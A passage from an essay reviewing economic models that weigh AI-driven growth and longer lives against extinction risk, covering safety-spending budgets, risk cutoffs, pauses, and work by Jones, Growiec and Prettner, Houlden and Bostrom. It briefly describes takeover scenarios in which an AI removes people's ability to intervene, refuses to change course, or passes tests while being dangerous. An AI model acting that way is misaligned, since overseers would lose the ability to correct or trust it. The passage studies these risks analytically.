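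| A security AI paralyses US hospitals, ports and banks | $13.3 trillion | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole country |
| An AI helps terrorists release engineered diseases | $14.4 trillion | Average of two estimates for Covid-19 |
| Shutting down runaway automated companies dislocates the economy for decades | $16.7 trillion | A 15% fall in world GDP, as in the first three years of the Great Depression |
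| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | Average of $600 trillion and $487 trillion |

The past disasters are sometimes a poor match for the scenarios. Stix and colleagues admit that three years of depression is a very conservative stand-in for decades of economic dislocation. The estimate for the engineered diseases assumes they would do about as much damage as Covid-19, though the scenario involves several biological weapons released around the world at once. That figure may be low even for Covid-19, since Shulman and Thornley cite an estimated cost of $16 trillion for the United States alone.

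The $600 trillion estimate for the cost of extinction comes from *Catastrophe*, a 2004 book by the judge Richard Posner, who valued each life at $50,000. At that value, $600 trillion represents 12 billion lives, nearly twice the number of people alive in 2004, so the total seems to include more than the living. The $487 trillion estimate is all the wealth in the world, which extinction would make worthless. The two estimates measure different things, so they don't support each other even though they are close. A higher value per life would have made Posner's much larger.

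Both are tiny next to an estimate based on the value of a statistical life:

| Method | Value per life | Cost of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All the world's wealth | – | $487 trillion |
| Posner | $50,000 | $600 trillion |
| Eight billion lives, with the US value scaled down to world income | about $1.6 million | about $13,000 trillion |
| Eight billion lives at the US value | $10 million | $80,000 trillion |

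World wealth is so much lower because it counts only what people own, not what their lives are worth to them, so somebody with no savings would add nothing to it. By the third method, the death of a tenth of humanity would cost about $1,300 trillion, more than twice Stix and colleagues' estimate for the death of everyone.

They use these costs only to rank disasters by severity on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 24 makes little difference. It matters much more in a comparison with an economic prize. By their estimate, a 1% chance of extinction has an expected cost of $5.4 trillion, or about 5% of a year's world output. If lives are valued in proportion to world income, the expected cost is $130 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

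### Jones's model of spending on safety

Jones avoids pricing extinction as a lump sum and asks what share of its income a society should spend on making extinction by AI less likely. At the best level of spending, one more dollar buys exactly as much safety as it costs in lost consumption. Economists call this a first-order condition, and here it works out to

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

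where s is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With deliberately low inputs of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 1.8% of its income.

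The full model depends on an assumption about how much spending reduces the risk. The baseline has a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. No amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, reducing it from 1% to 0.75%. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

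| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable part | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |

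More effective safety research can lower the best budget, as in the sixth row, because less money is then needed to get most of the benefit that spending can provide.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In 65% of the runs it was at least 1%, or more than $310 billion a year for the United States according to Gilson (2026). If the maximum risk is 10% instead of 2%, the average rises to 20.7%.

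In 33.1% of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero. The first dollar does the most good in this model, so if it isn't worth spending, no later dollar is either. It isn't worth spending when the risk is very small, when little of the risk can be removed, or when money hardly affects it. In the baseline, the first dollar's benefit is about three times its cost, so making any one of these inputs five times less favorable brings the best amount down to zero. Most of the simulations with zero spending combine a low risk with an ineffective way of reducing it, so the result is not an argument against valuing lives highly.

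However, the baseline result is inconsistent with the model's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones's rough calculation had valued removing an entire 1% risk at 5–10% of income a year, so 15.8% a year is too much to pay for removing a third of that risk.

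The model measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. If both are measured in years, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Most of the simulated runs would also give zero, and the quick estimate of 1.8% would fall to about 0.2% a year over a decade.

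Large spending is then justified only if the risk is higher or the measures are more effective. With a 5% risk of extinction and the other baseline assumptions unchanged, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was also 5%, though the survey question included outcomes short of extinction.

### People alive now and people not yet born

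Many arguments for reducing extinction risk depend on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future people don't matter at all. They consider disasters that kill at least five billion people through nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI. They use published estimates of these risks to put the average American's chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years at about 1%.

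They propose a package of precautions, including vaccine development, systems that detect new diseases in wastewater, and research on AI safety, and assume that it would cost $400 billion and cut the ten-year risk of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The disaster kills at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
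2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, the highest official rate, leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of this benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package's benefits exceed its cost without counting anyone else. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point reduction is more realistic. Using that figure, a higher value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

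The disagreement with the corrected version of Jones's baseline is over how much it costs to save a life. The package costs about $2.2 million for each American life it is expected to save, while the first dollars in Jones's baseline save lives at about $25 million each. A government that values a life at $10 million should therefore fund the package but not the spending in Jones's baseline. Neither cost figure comes from measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1-point reduction by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and judge whether the precautions would avert a disaster in at least one in 1,000 of them. If the true reduction were below about 0.06 points, the package would fail their most cautious test. Most of the package's money goes to preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion goes to AI safety.

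One reply is that existing lives justify cheap precautions, but much of the case for more expensive ones still rests on future lives. If only living people count, a disaster that kills all eight billion is just 1.6 times as bad as one that kills five billion, even though the second leaves three billion survivors who could rebuild. Many people see a much bigger difference once they think about it. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked respondents to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

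Shulman and Thornley accept that their approach would justify less spending than one that gave overwhelming weight to future people. For instance, it would justify little spending on underground refuges, which would save very few of the people alive today but might let humanity recover. They propose also counting what citizens would willingly pay for the sake of future generations. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually, enough for extensive refuges. They also think that the best measures for protecting the future already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, so spending more would reduce the risk of extinction only a little.

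That seems reasonable for vaccines and safety research, but less so for holding back AI itself. Giving up years of economic growth and new medicines could cost the present generation far more than $400 billion, so saving existing lives might not be enough to justify it unless the danger was high. Counting lives in other countries strengthens the case. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It is too expensive for the US alone by their cautious calculation, but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost.

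The value of future lives is hard to estimate because it depends almost entirely on how many people the analyst includes. Jones adds one future generation as large as today's population and gives each member twice the value of a living person, because a newborn has about twice as much life left as an average American. This triples the loss from extinction and raises baseline spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. With the units corrected, baseline spending rises from zero to about 2.7% of GDP. Adding a hundred such generations would make the total loss 201 times the loss from the deaths of living people alone.

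Discounting can reduce the weight given to future deaths just as dramatically. At 7% a year, a death a century from now counts for less than 1/800 of a death today, while at 2% it counts for about a seventh. Both rates are in official use in the US. A government could therefore justify nearly any budget through two choices that aren't about AI: how many generations to count and which discount rate to use.

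### When the worst cases dominate

Expected loss can also grow without limit. Suppose a $1 trillion loss has a 1% chance, a $10 trillion loss a 0.1% chance, a $100 trillion loss a 0.01% chance, and so on. Each possibility adds $10 billion to the expected loss, so the total has no upper limit. If the probability instead fell a hundredfold at each step, the contributions would be $10 billion, $1 billion, $0.1 billion and so on, which add up to about $11.1 billion. A distribution has a "fat tail" when the probability of extreme losses falls slowly, as in the first case.

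Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that we should expect fat tails when we don't know the structure of a threat. An insurer can estimate the odds of a house fire from millions of houses, but we have only one warming planet, and new evidence can't rule out the worst possibilities quickly enough to make them negligible. Under Weitzman's "dismal theorem", the expected loss can then be infinite, in which case cost-benefit analysis would justify sacrificing almost anything to reduce the danger slightly. The structure of the threat from advanced AI is at least as uncertain as that of climate change, since nobody has observed advanced AI yet.

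Nordhaus (2010) objects that the theorem holds only if probabilities fall slowly enough as outcomes get worse, and if people dislike risk so strongly that they see no limit to how bad the worst outcomes are. If only living people count, the loss from AI has a limit, because the death toll can't exceed the current population. If extinction is valued at a loss of $13,000 trillion, a 10% risk of it has an expected cost of $1,300 trillion, which is enormous but finite. The loss is unlimited only if the future being lost has no limit, or if some fates are far worse than death.

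An infinite expected loss would be useless for choosing between policies. Holding back AI might leave humanity without a cure for some future plague. If that danger also has a fat tail, both choices have an infinite expected loss, and comparing the two can't show which is better.

Weitzman replied to an earlier version of the criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to their technical form (Weitzman, 2011). Those ideas hold up better than the theorem. Most of the expected cost of a poorly understood danger can come from very unlikely, very bad outcomes, which are the ones forecasters know least about. An estimate based on a typical disaster, such as another Covid-19, could easily miss most of that cost.

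### Several catastrophes at once

A country that spends heavily on AI safety has less to spend on preventing pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that even if preventing each of several catastrophes would be worth the cost on its own, preventing them all may be a mistake.

For example, suppose a household with $100,000 a year to spend faces three dangers, each of which costs $30,000 a year to remove. The first payment leaves it with $70,000, the second with $40,000, and the third with $10,000. If γ is 2, the second payment reduces the household's welfare by 2.5 times as much as the first, and the third by 17.5 times as much. If the benefit of removing any one danger is 1.5 times the welfare loss from the first payment, removing each danger is worthwhile when considered alone, but the household should pay to remove only one.

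The benefit of removing one danger also depends on the others. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 50% chance of killing everybody. The chance of surviving both is 25%. Removing one raises it to 50%, and removing the other as well raises it to 100%, so the second removal saves twice as many lives on average as the first. Protection against AI is worth more in a world that has already reduced the risk of nuclear war, because the people it saves are more likely to stay alive.

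This matters more for larger budgets. Shulman and Thornley's whole package costs about 0.13% of US GDP a year over a decade, which is too little to make the country noticeably poorer, so it is fine to assess it on its own. Spending 8% of GDP a year on AI safety should be assessed alongside other spending, because a government that spent as much on each of three other dangers would be spending almost a third of the country's income.

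## Weighing higher consumption against the risk of extinction

Dollars are a poor unit for comparing extinction with an enormous economic gain, because an extra dollar means much less to a rich person than to a poor one. Economists therefore convert both into utility, a measure of how well off people are. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses this approach to ask how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for higher consumption. A "social planner", an imagined government that decides for everyone, makes this choice to maximize their total expected utility.

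### How long to run a risky AI

In Jones's simpler model, consumption grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and each year there is a probability δ that everybody dies. When the planner turns it off, both the growth and the danger stop. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

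The planner should leave the AI on as long as a bit more of it does more good than harm. Let u(c) be the utility of living for a year with consumption c, and let u′(c) be the utility of one extra dollar. Running the AI for another year adds about g × c dollars to consumption, which are worth g × c × u′(c). It also brings a probability δ of losing u(c) altogether. The gain and the loss are equal when

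δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c)

which rearranges to

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate cancel because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

Jones spreads the usual $10 million value of a statistical life over 40 remaining years, which gives $250,000 a year. An average American consumes $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption today (v ≈ 6). If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10. The planner should then run the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

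How rich that is depends on the risk aversion coefficient, γ. On a graph of utility against consumption, the curve climbs steeply at first, when extra money buys food and shelter, and then flattens. If γ is 1, which economists call log utility, the curve rises without limit, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so the curve approaches a ceiling it never reaches. Utility is "bounded" in this way whenever γ is above 1.

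For 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, Jones gets:

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption is multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With log utility, v(c) is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption (counting today's consumption as 1), so v reaches 10 when consumption is e⁴, or about 55, times today's level. With γ at 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. The planner with log utility accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction, while the planner with γ at 2 stops after less than five years.

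If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption, so the planner should never turn the AI on, whatever γ is. But this result is sensitive to the value placed on life. In the later paper on safety spending, Jones values a life at about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 years of consumption for each of the 40 remaining years. With that value, a planner with log utility would run the AI for about five years and accept a total risk of nearly 10%.

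With log utility, making AI safer can increase the total risk of extinction, because the planner then runs the AI for longer. If the yearly risk falls from 1% to 0.5%, the planner runs it for 140 years instead of 40, and the total risk rises from 33% to 50%. With γ at 2, the same improvement raises the total risk only from 4% to 5%.

Since v rises with consumption, the model implies that rich and poor people will disagree about AI. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 13 years of consumption to someone who consumes twice the US average and 2.5 to someone who consumes half the average. If AI offers 10% growth at a 1% yearly risk, the richer person should reject it outright and the poorer one should be eager to accept it. Countries could disagree too, because a poor country has more to gain from the same growth rate.

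### A one-time gamble

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. The planner either launches the AI, which kills everybody at once with some probability, or never uses it. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, but if people survive the launch, it grows by 10% a year or jumps immediately to infinity. The risk cutoff, δ*, is the highest probability of extinction at which launching is worthwhile.

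| γ | Cutoff with 10% growth | Cutoff with infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

These cutoffs leave out any improvement in health, which would raise them a lot.

Infinite wealth is worth little when γ is 2 because utility is then 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. A planner who expected no growth without AI would be comparing a certain 6 with a chance of 7, and would accept an extinction risk of up to 1/7, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would also raise utility toward 7, though more slowly. Averaged over the future, with later years counting for less, 2% growth gives a utility of 6.5. Infinite wealth from AI can then add only 0.5, and the cutoff is 0.5/7, or 7.1%. If AI instead raised growth to 10%, average utility would be 6.83 and the cutoff would be 0.33/6.83, or 4.9%.

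Log utility, or any less curved function, has no ceiling, so Jones finds that the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones considers this unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt that log utility suits gambles of this size. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider 1.5 a realistic value of γ, based on studies of individual behavior. With that value, Jones's formula gives cutoffs of about 10% for fast growth and 17% for infinite consumption, roughly twice those for γ = 2.

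These differences are large enough to change the decision. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median probability of 3% for extinction by AI this century. If launching an AI that brought 10% growth carried that risk, the planner should launch it when γ is 2 and refuse when γ is 3. Nobody has measured γ well enough to settle this, and the existing evidence comes from people facing much smaller changes in income than a 55-fold rise.

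Giving more weight to the future makes the planner more cautious. The cutoffs in the table use an effective discount rate of 2% a year, half of it from ordinary mortality. If that rate is 0.55% instead, the cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, and it approaches zero as the discount rate does. Ordinary growth will make people rich eventually, so a patient planner has less reason to risk extinction to get there sooner.

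The cutoff applies to a single decision, but AI companies release one generation of models after another. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) examines repeated use of these cutoffs. A society that accepted a 4.9% risk ten times would have a 39% chance of extinction, but it would also be misapplying the model. Once AI has brought 10% growth, a planner whose γ is 2 has only 0.17 of utility left to gain and should accept at most 2.4% more risk, even for infinite consumption. If the planner recalculates the cutoff each time, the total accepted risk cannot exceed 7.1%, no matter how many generations of AI there are.

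#### The ceiling and the zero point

The low cutoffs depend on the ceiling staying fixed. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024), a post that explains and extends Jones's work, mentions an objection by the economist Philip Trammell that new products may raise the ceiling. Someone with unlimited wealth can probably live better today than they could have a thousand years ago, because there are more things to buy. If AI brought infinite consumption and raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the cutoff with γ at 2 would rise from 7.1% to almost 19%.

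Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, an arbitrary reference point that is harmless in itself, but the rest of the curve has to fit the value that Americans place on their lives. With γ at 2, utility is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year. The model then counts such a person as worse off than if they were dead, though many people live on less and clearly want to stay alive. This matters more for a decision about the world than for one about the US. It also suggests that a single curve can't describe both poverty and extreme wealth.

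### When the disaster comes later

Jones's one-time gamble ends at launch. An AI could instead behave well for decades and then do something fatal. Growiec and Prettner build their model around this possibility. They consider "transformative AI", which can do every economically valuable task better than people, and divide its future into four steps, each with its own probability:

- p₁: transformative AI arrives.
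- p₂: it takes over the important decisions, and people can no longer intervene.
- p₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the beginning.
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but it can't correct them when circumstances change.

The probability of doom is then p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. If every step has a 50% chance, this is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%.

The same four numbers also determine the chance of a good outcome, in which AI takes over, keeps good goals and makes everybody rich. Growiec and Prettner made up several sets of probabilities to match well-known people's estimates of doom. In one set, the chance of doom is 19% and the chance of the good takeover is 6%. In another, the chances are 15% and 65%. The risks of doom are similar, but the second gamble is much better, so the probability of doom alone isn't enough to decide whether to build the AI.

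They also describe five ways in which a takeover could go wrong:

- The AI may not care about people at all.
- Its idea of human consumption may leave out something vital, such as fresh water or breathable air.
- It may count something deadly as consumption, such as a new addictive drug.
- Side effects of very fast growth, such as pollution, may build up while the AI refuses to change course.
- The AI may simply stop working, after people have forgotten how to run the economy without it.

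In their baseline, consumption grows by 30% a year after a takeover and by 1.75% without one, and the discount rate is 3%. The results show how much danger the planner would accept:

| Type of danger | Log utility | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction is certain, but comes later | Acceptable if at least 42 years away | Acceptable if at least 196 years away |
| A one-time risk at takeover | Up to 45% | Up to 0.28% |
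| A risk of extinction after 50 years, plus a 0.003% risk at takeover | Any probability | Up to 1.2% |
| A yearly risk that rises with consumption towards a limit | Limit of up to 1.7% a year | Limit of up to 0.009% a year |

The planner tolerates a higher risk of extinction when it would come later, because later benefits are discounted. At a discount rate of 3% a year, benefits after year 50 make up only about 22% of the present value of a constant stream, so losing them reduces the planner's total welfare much less than losing everything. With log utility, the planner would even accept certain extinction in 50 years, which is hard to take seriously as advice to a government.

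If the yearly risk instead rises without limit with the logarithm of consumption, growth itself shortens humanity's expected future. The planner whose γ is 1.5 should then never build the AI, unless the link between consumption and danger is almost zero.

Growiec and Prettner agree with Jones that γ matters more than almost anything else, and that faster growth can't justify much risk once utility has a ceiling. With γ at 1.5, raising growth from 5% to 40% a year lifts the one-time cutoff only from 0.11% to 0.30%. Their claim that a more patient population accepts a higher immediate risk holds for their log results, but at γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% reduces the cutoff from 0.28% to 0.08%, as Jones's model would predict.

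#### Why their cutoff is so much lower

A cutoff of 0.28% is far below the 10% that Jones's formula gives for the same γ, even though Growiec and Prettner assume three times as much growth. Most of the difference comes from how they value life. They set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth around 430 years of consumption (about $17 million at $40,000 a year), compared with 6 in Jones's model.

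If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption and the rest of Growiec and Prettner's baseline stays the same, the cutoff rises from 0.28% to about 16%. With ordinary values of a statistical life, their model therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. The log utility results are less affected, because log utility makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption.

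Growiec and Prettner also assume that growth can explode only if AI takes over, arguing that human decision-makers would be too slow. The planner must therefore choose between a takeover and growth at its historical rate. If people could stay in charge and still get 5% growth from AI, the alternative to a takeover would be more attractive, and the 0.28% cutoff would fall to about 0.17%.

They also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the danger, and give results only for log utility because the amounts are even larger when γ is higher. To eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. Consumption in this world grows by 30% a year, so people who gave up that much would be only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. The first few years would still be awful, since an American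 who normally consumes $40,000 would have to live on $5,000.

Growiec and Prettner take these amounts as evidence of "colossal" underinvestment in AI safety. They may be right that the world spends too little, but a high willingness to pay for complete safety doesn't show that anyone can provide it. The case for a larger budget also needs an estimate of how much risk the money would remove, as in Jones's model of safety spending.

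### Waiting for safer AI

In both of Jones's models, the danger from AI never changes. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while safety research reduces the danger, and to use a cutoff only when waiting no longer helps. Houlden adds this possibility to the simpler model.

Houlden first corrects the assumption that consumption stops growing when the AI is off. In the extended model, consumption still grows by 2% a year when the AI is off, and the danger arrives over time rather than all at once. For near-log utility, 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk of extinction falls from about 31% to 14%. The simple model's most alarming result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that AI is the only source of growth.

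Houlden then considers a six-month pause before an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk. The planner gives up six months of very fast growth, and the yearly risk falls to either 0.95% or 0.9% for as long as the planner runs the AI. Houlden finds the pause worthwhile only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. At best, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%, and when it isn't worthwhile, it lowers that value by around 0.4%.

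The planner can also choose how long to pause. Suppose the yearly risk falls by 10% for each year of waiting. Houlden originally found that a pause made sense only if γ or the discount rate was low. In some of those cases, the best pauses were 5 and 13 years, which cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6% and 0.27%, respectively.

In August 2025, Houlden added a correction because the computer code had been finding local optima, which are better than slightly longer or shorter pauses but not necessarily the best overall. With the new code, a pause is worthwhile in some cases where the original table had none. For γ = 2, a 4% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the best pause in the model is about five years. The planner would then run the AI for a little under five years, and the total risk would be 2.8%, compared with 3.3% without a pause.

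That pause raises the planner's expected utility by only about 0.2%, so the case for it in this model isn't strong. But the result reverses the earlier impression that people with a realistic aversion to risk should never wait. It also depends heavily on how quickly the danger falls, which nobody knows. Houlden points out that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer without investment in safety research.

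#### Learning before adopting

Waiting can be useful even if it doesn't make AI any safer, because people may find out how dangerous it is. As an invented example, suppose AI has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing a gain of 30, and a 10% chance of doing irreversible damage of 100. The expected value of adopting it now is 90% × 30 − 10% × 100, or 17. Now suppose a country can wait five years and learn for certain whether the AI is safe, but the delay reduces the gain to 20. It would then adopt the AI only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 90% × 20, or 18. Waiting is slightly better, even though adopting now would be better than never adopting.

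This changes if the country can reverse the damage. If switching off a harmful AI and repairing what it did would cost only 5, adopting immediately is worth 27 − 0.5, or 26.5, so the country should adopt and fix any problems afterwards. Extinction is the clearest case of irreversible damage, but milder harms could also be hard to undo, such as an economy's dependence on an unsafe system.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model this choice for an economy with many sectors, in which society gradually learns about the risks. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. Jones summarises their work as showing that delay can be best when the costs are partly irreversible. A government in Acemoglu and Lensman's model can begin with a few sectors and add others as it learns more, whereas Jones's second planner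 must use AI fully or not at all.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a higher growth rate can make slower adoption of a technology optimal. This happens if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, because faster growth then increases the harm from a mistake. Private firms will adopt the technology too quickly if they don't bear all the harm they cause. A rule that treats every sector alike helps, but generally doesn't produce the best outcome.

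This is hard to apply to extinction because society can't learn from the disaster itself. It has to rely on tests, small accidents and research, and a dangerous AI might appear safe on all three. If five years of testing couldn't tell a safe system from an unsafe one, the country in the example would lose part of the gain without learning anything about the risk.

### One death, everyone's death and who decides

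Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the cutoffs.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, offer a reason for treating the risk of individual death differently from the risk of extinction. Having children can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. If a tenth of every generation dies early and the rest have enough children, the population can go on indefinitely. If every generation instead faces a 10% chance that everyone dies, humanity has a 12% chance of lasting 20 generations. People whose instincts developed under the first kind of risk may therefore be too relaxed about the second.

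harsimony tries to build this difference into the model by making the planner averse to risks to the population as a whole. The AI in this version brings infinite consumption and raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. If every additional person counts equally, the planner accepts a 52% risk of extinction. If additional people count for less and less, the figure drops to 8%. An intermediate version gives 36%, but it sets today's population to one unit and then takes the logarithm, which is zero. The people alive today are then worth no more than an empty planet, so that figure isn't much use.

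The planner also ignores how the gains are shared. If γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption to half the population, while everyone else continues with 2% growth, average utility is 6.75 rather than 7. The cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.7%, because the half who miss out face the same chance of death but gain nothing from AI.

In reality, no planner makes the choice for everyone. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide, and think these people's public behaviour suggests an unusually low aversion to existential risk. By Jones's figures, a leader with near-log utility would accept a 35% chance of extinction for 10% growth, while a citizen whose γ is 2 would accept no more than 4.9%. The leader could sincerely believe the gamble was in everybody's interest.

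Even two governments that agree with their citizens can end up taking too much risk. Suppose each of two countries can launch an AI that gives it 10% growth and has a 4% chance of killing everyone in both. The dangers are independent, neither country benefits from the other's growth, and γ is 2. The expected utilities are:

| | The rival holds back | The rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| A country holds back | 6.50 | 6.24 |
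| A country launches | 6.56 | 6.30 |

Because 4% is below the 4.9% cutoff, both countries launch and get 6.30 each, though they would get 6.50 each if both held back. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, and the same would happen for any risk per country between about 2.5% and 4.9%.

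## Weighing longer lives against the risk of extinction

The cutoffs in Jones's model are low because money can add only so much utility. With γ at 2, even infinite wealth raises the utility of a year of life only from 6 to 7, while a second year of life adds another 6. Extra years don't lose value as people get richer. Extinction also takes away years of life, so the gain from longer lives and the loss from extinction are in the same unit.

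Suppose people face a 1% chance of dying each year, and an AI cuts this to 0.5% but adds a 0.4% yearly chance that everyone dies. Each person's total risk falls from 1% to 0.9%, so they can expect to live longer with the AI. Jones points out that only the sum of the two risks matters to an individual.

Jones then assumes that AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The cutoffs for a one-time risk become:

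| γ | 10% growth, mortality unchanged | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Nearly all of the increase in the cutoff for γ = 2 and γ = 3 comes from health. With γ at 2, Jones's formula still gives a cutoff of about 26% even if growth stays at its usual 2%. Halving mortality lowers the planner's effective discount rate from 2% a year to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of good years worth a third more. A 25% risk of losing everything offsets that gain. Raising γ from 2 to 3 now hardly changes the cutoff, though it more than halved it when the only benefit was money.

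A more patient planner was more cautious when AI brought only wealth, but when AI also halves mortality, lowering the discount rate raises the cutoff to 91% for both γ = 2 and γ = 3. The effective discount rate here is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, so AI makes the future about 11 times as valuable.

That result is fragile because it depends on a rate very close to zero. Jones also holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. After a thousand years there would be about 150 times as many people as otherwise, and much of the 91% comes from them. Jones therefore gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year, nobody discounts the future, and everyone lives a fixed number of years. The planner's total is then

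(1 − risk of extinction) × births × years per life × utility per year

Doubling the years per life justifies a risk of up to 50%, because a 50% chance of twice as many years leaves the expected number of years unchanged. That risk is still enormous, but it is much easier to see where the figure comes from.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes a similar calculation for people who are already alive. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during it but will certainly die without treatment. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no good reason. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill them and reverse ageing.

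The basic model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 more years. With a probability x that the launch immediately kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If the AI added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the limit would be 33%. It would be 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good as life today.

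Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The same condition then favours a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people if the other 3% live for 1,400 years, because the average across everyone is 42 years. Hardly anybody would agree to that, so a rise in average life expectancy is not enough to make a gamble acceptable. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

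### How long to wait

Delaying the launch of advanced AI could make it safer, just as a patient might postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. Suppose an immediate launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety research reduces the remaining risk by 10% each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and an 80% chance that an immediate launch would have succeeded and given them a long life. Waiting therefore also takes about two points off their chance of a long life, and the best wait is only eight months.

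In general, the best waiting time is

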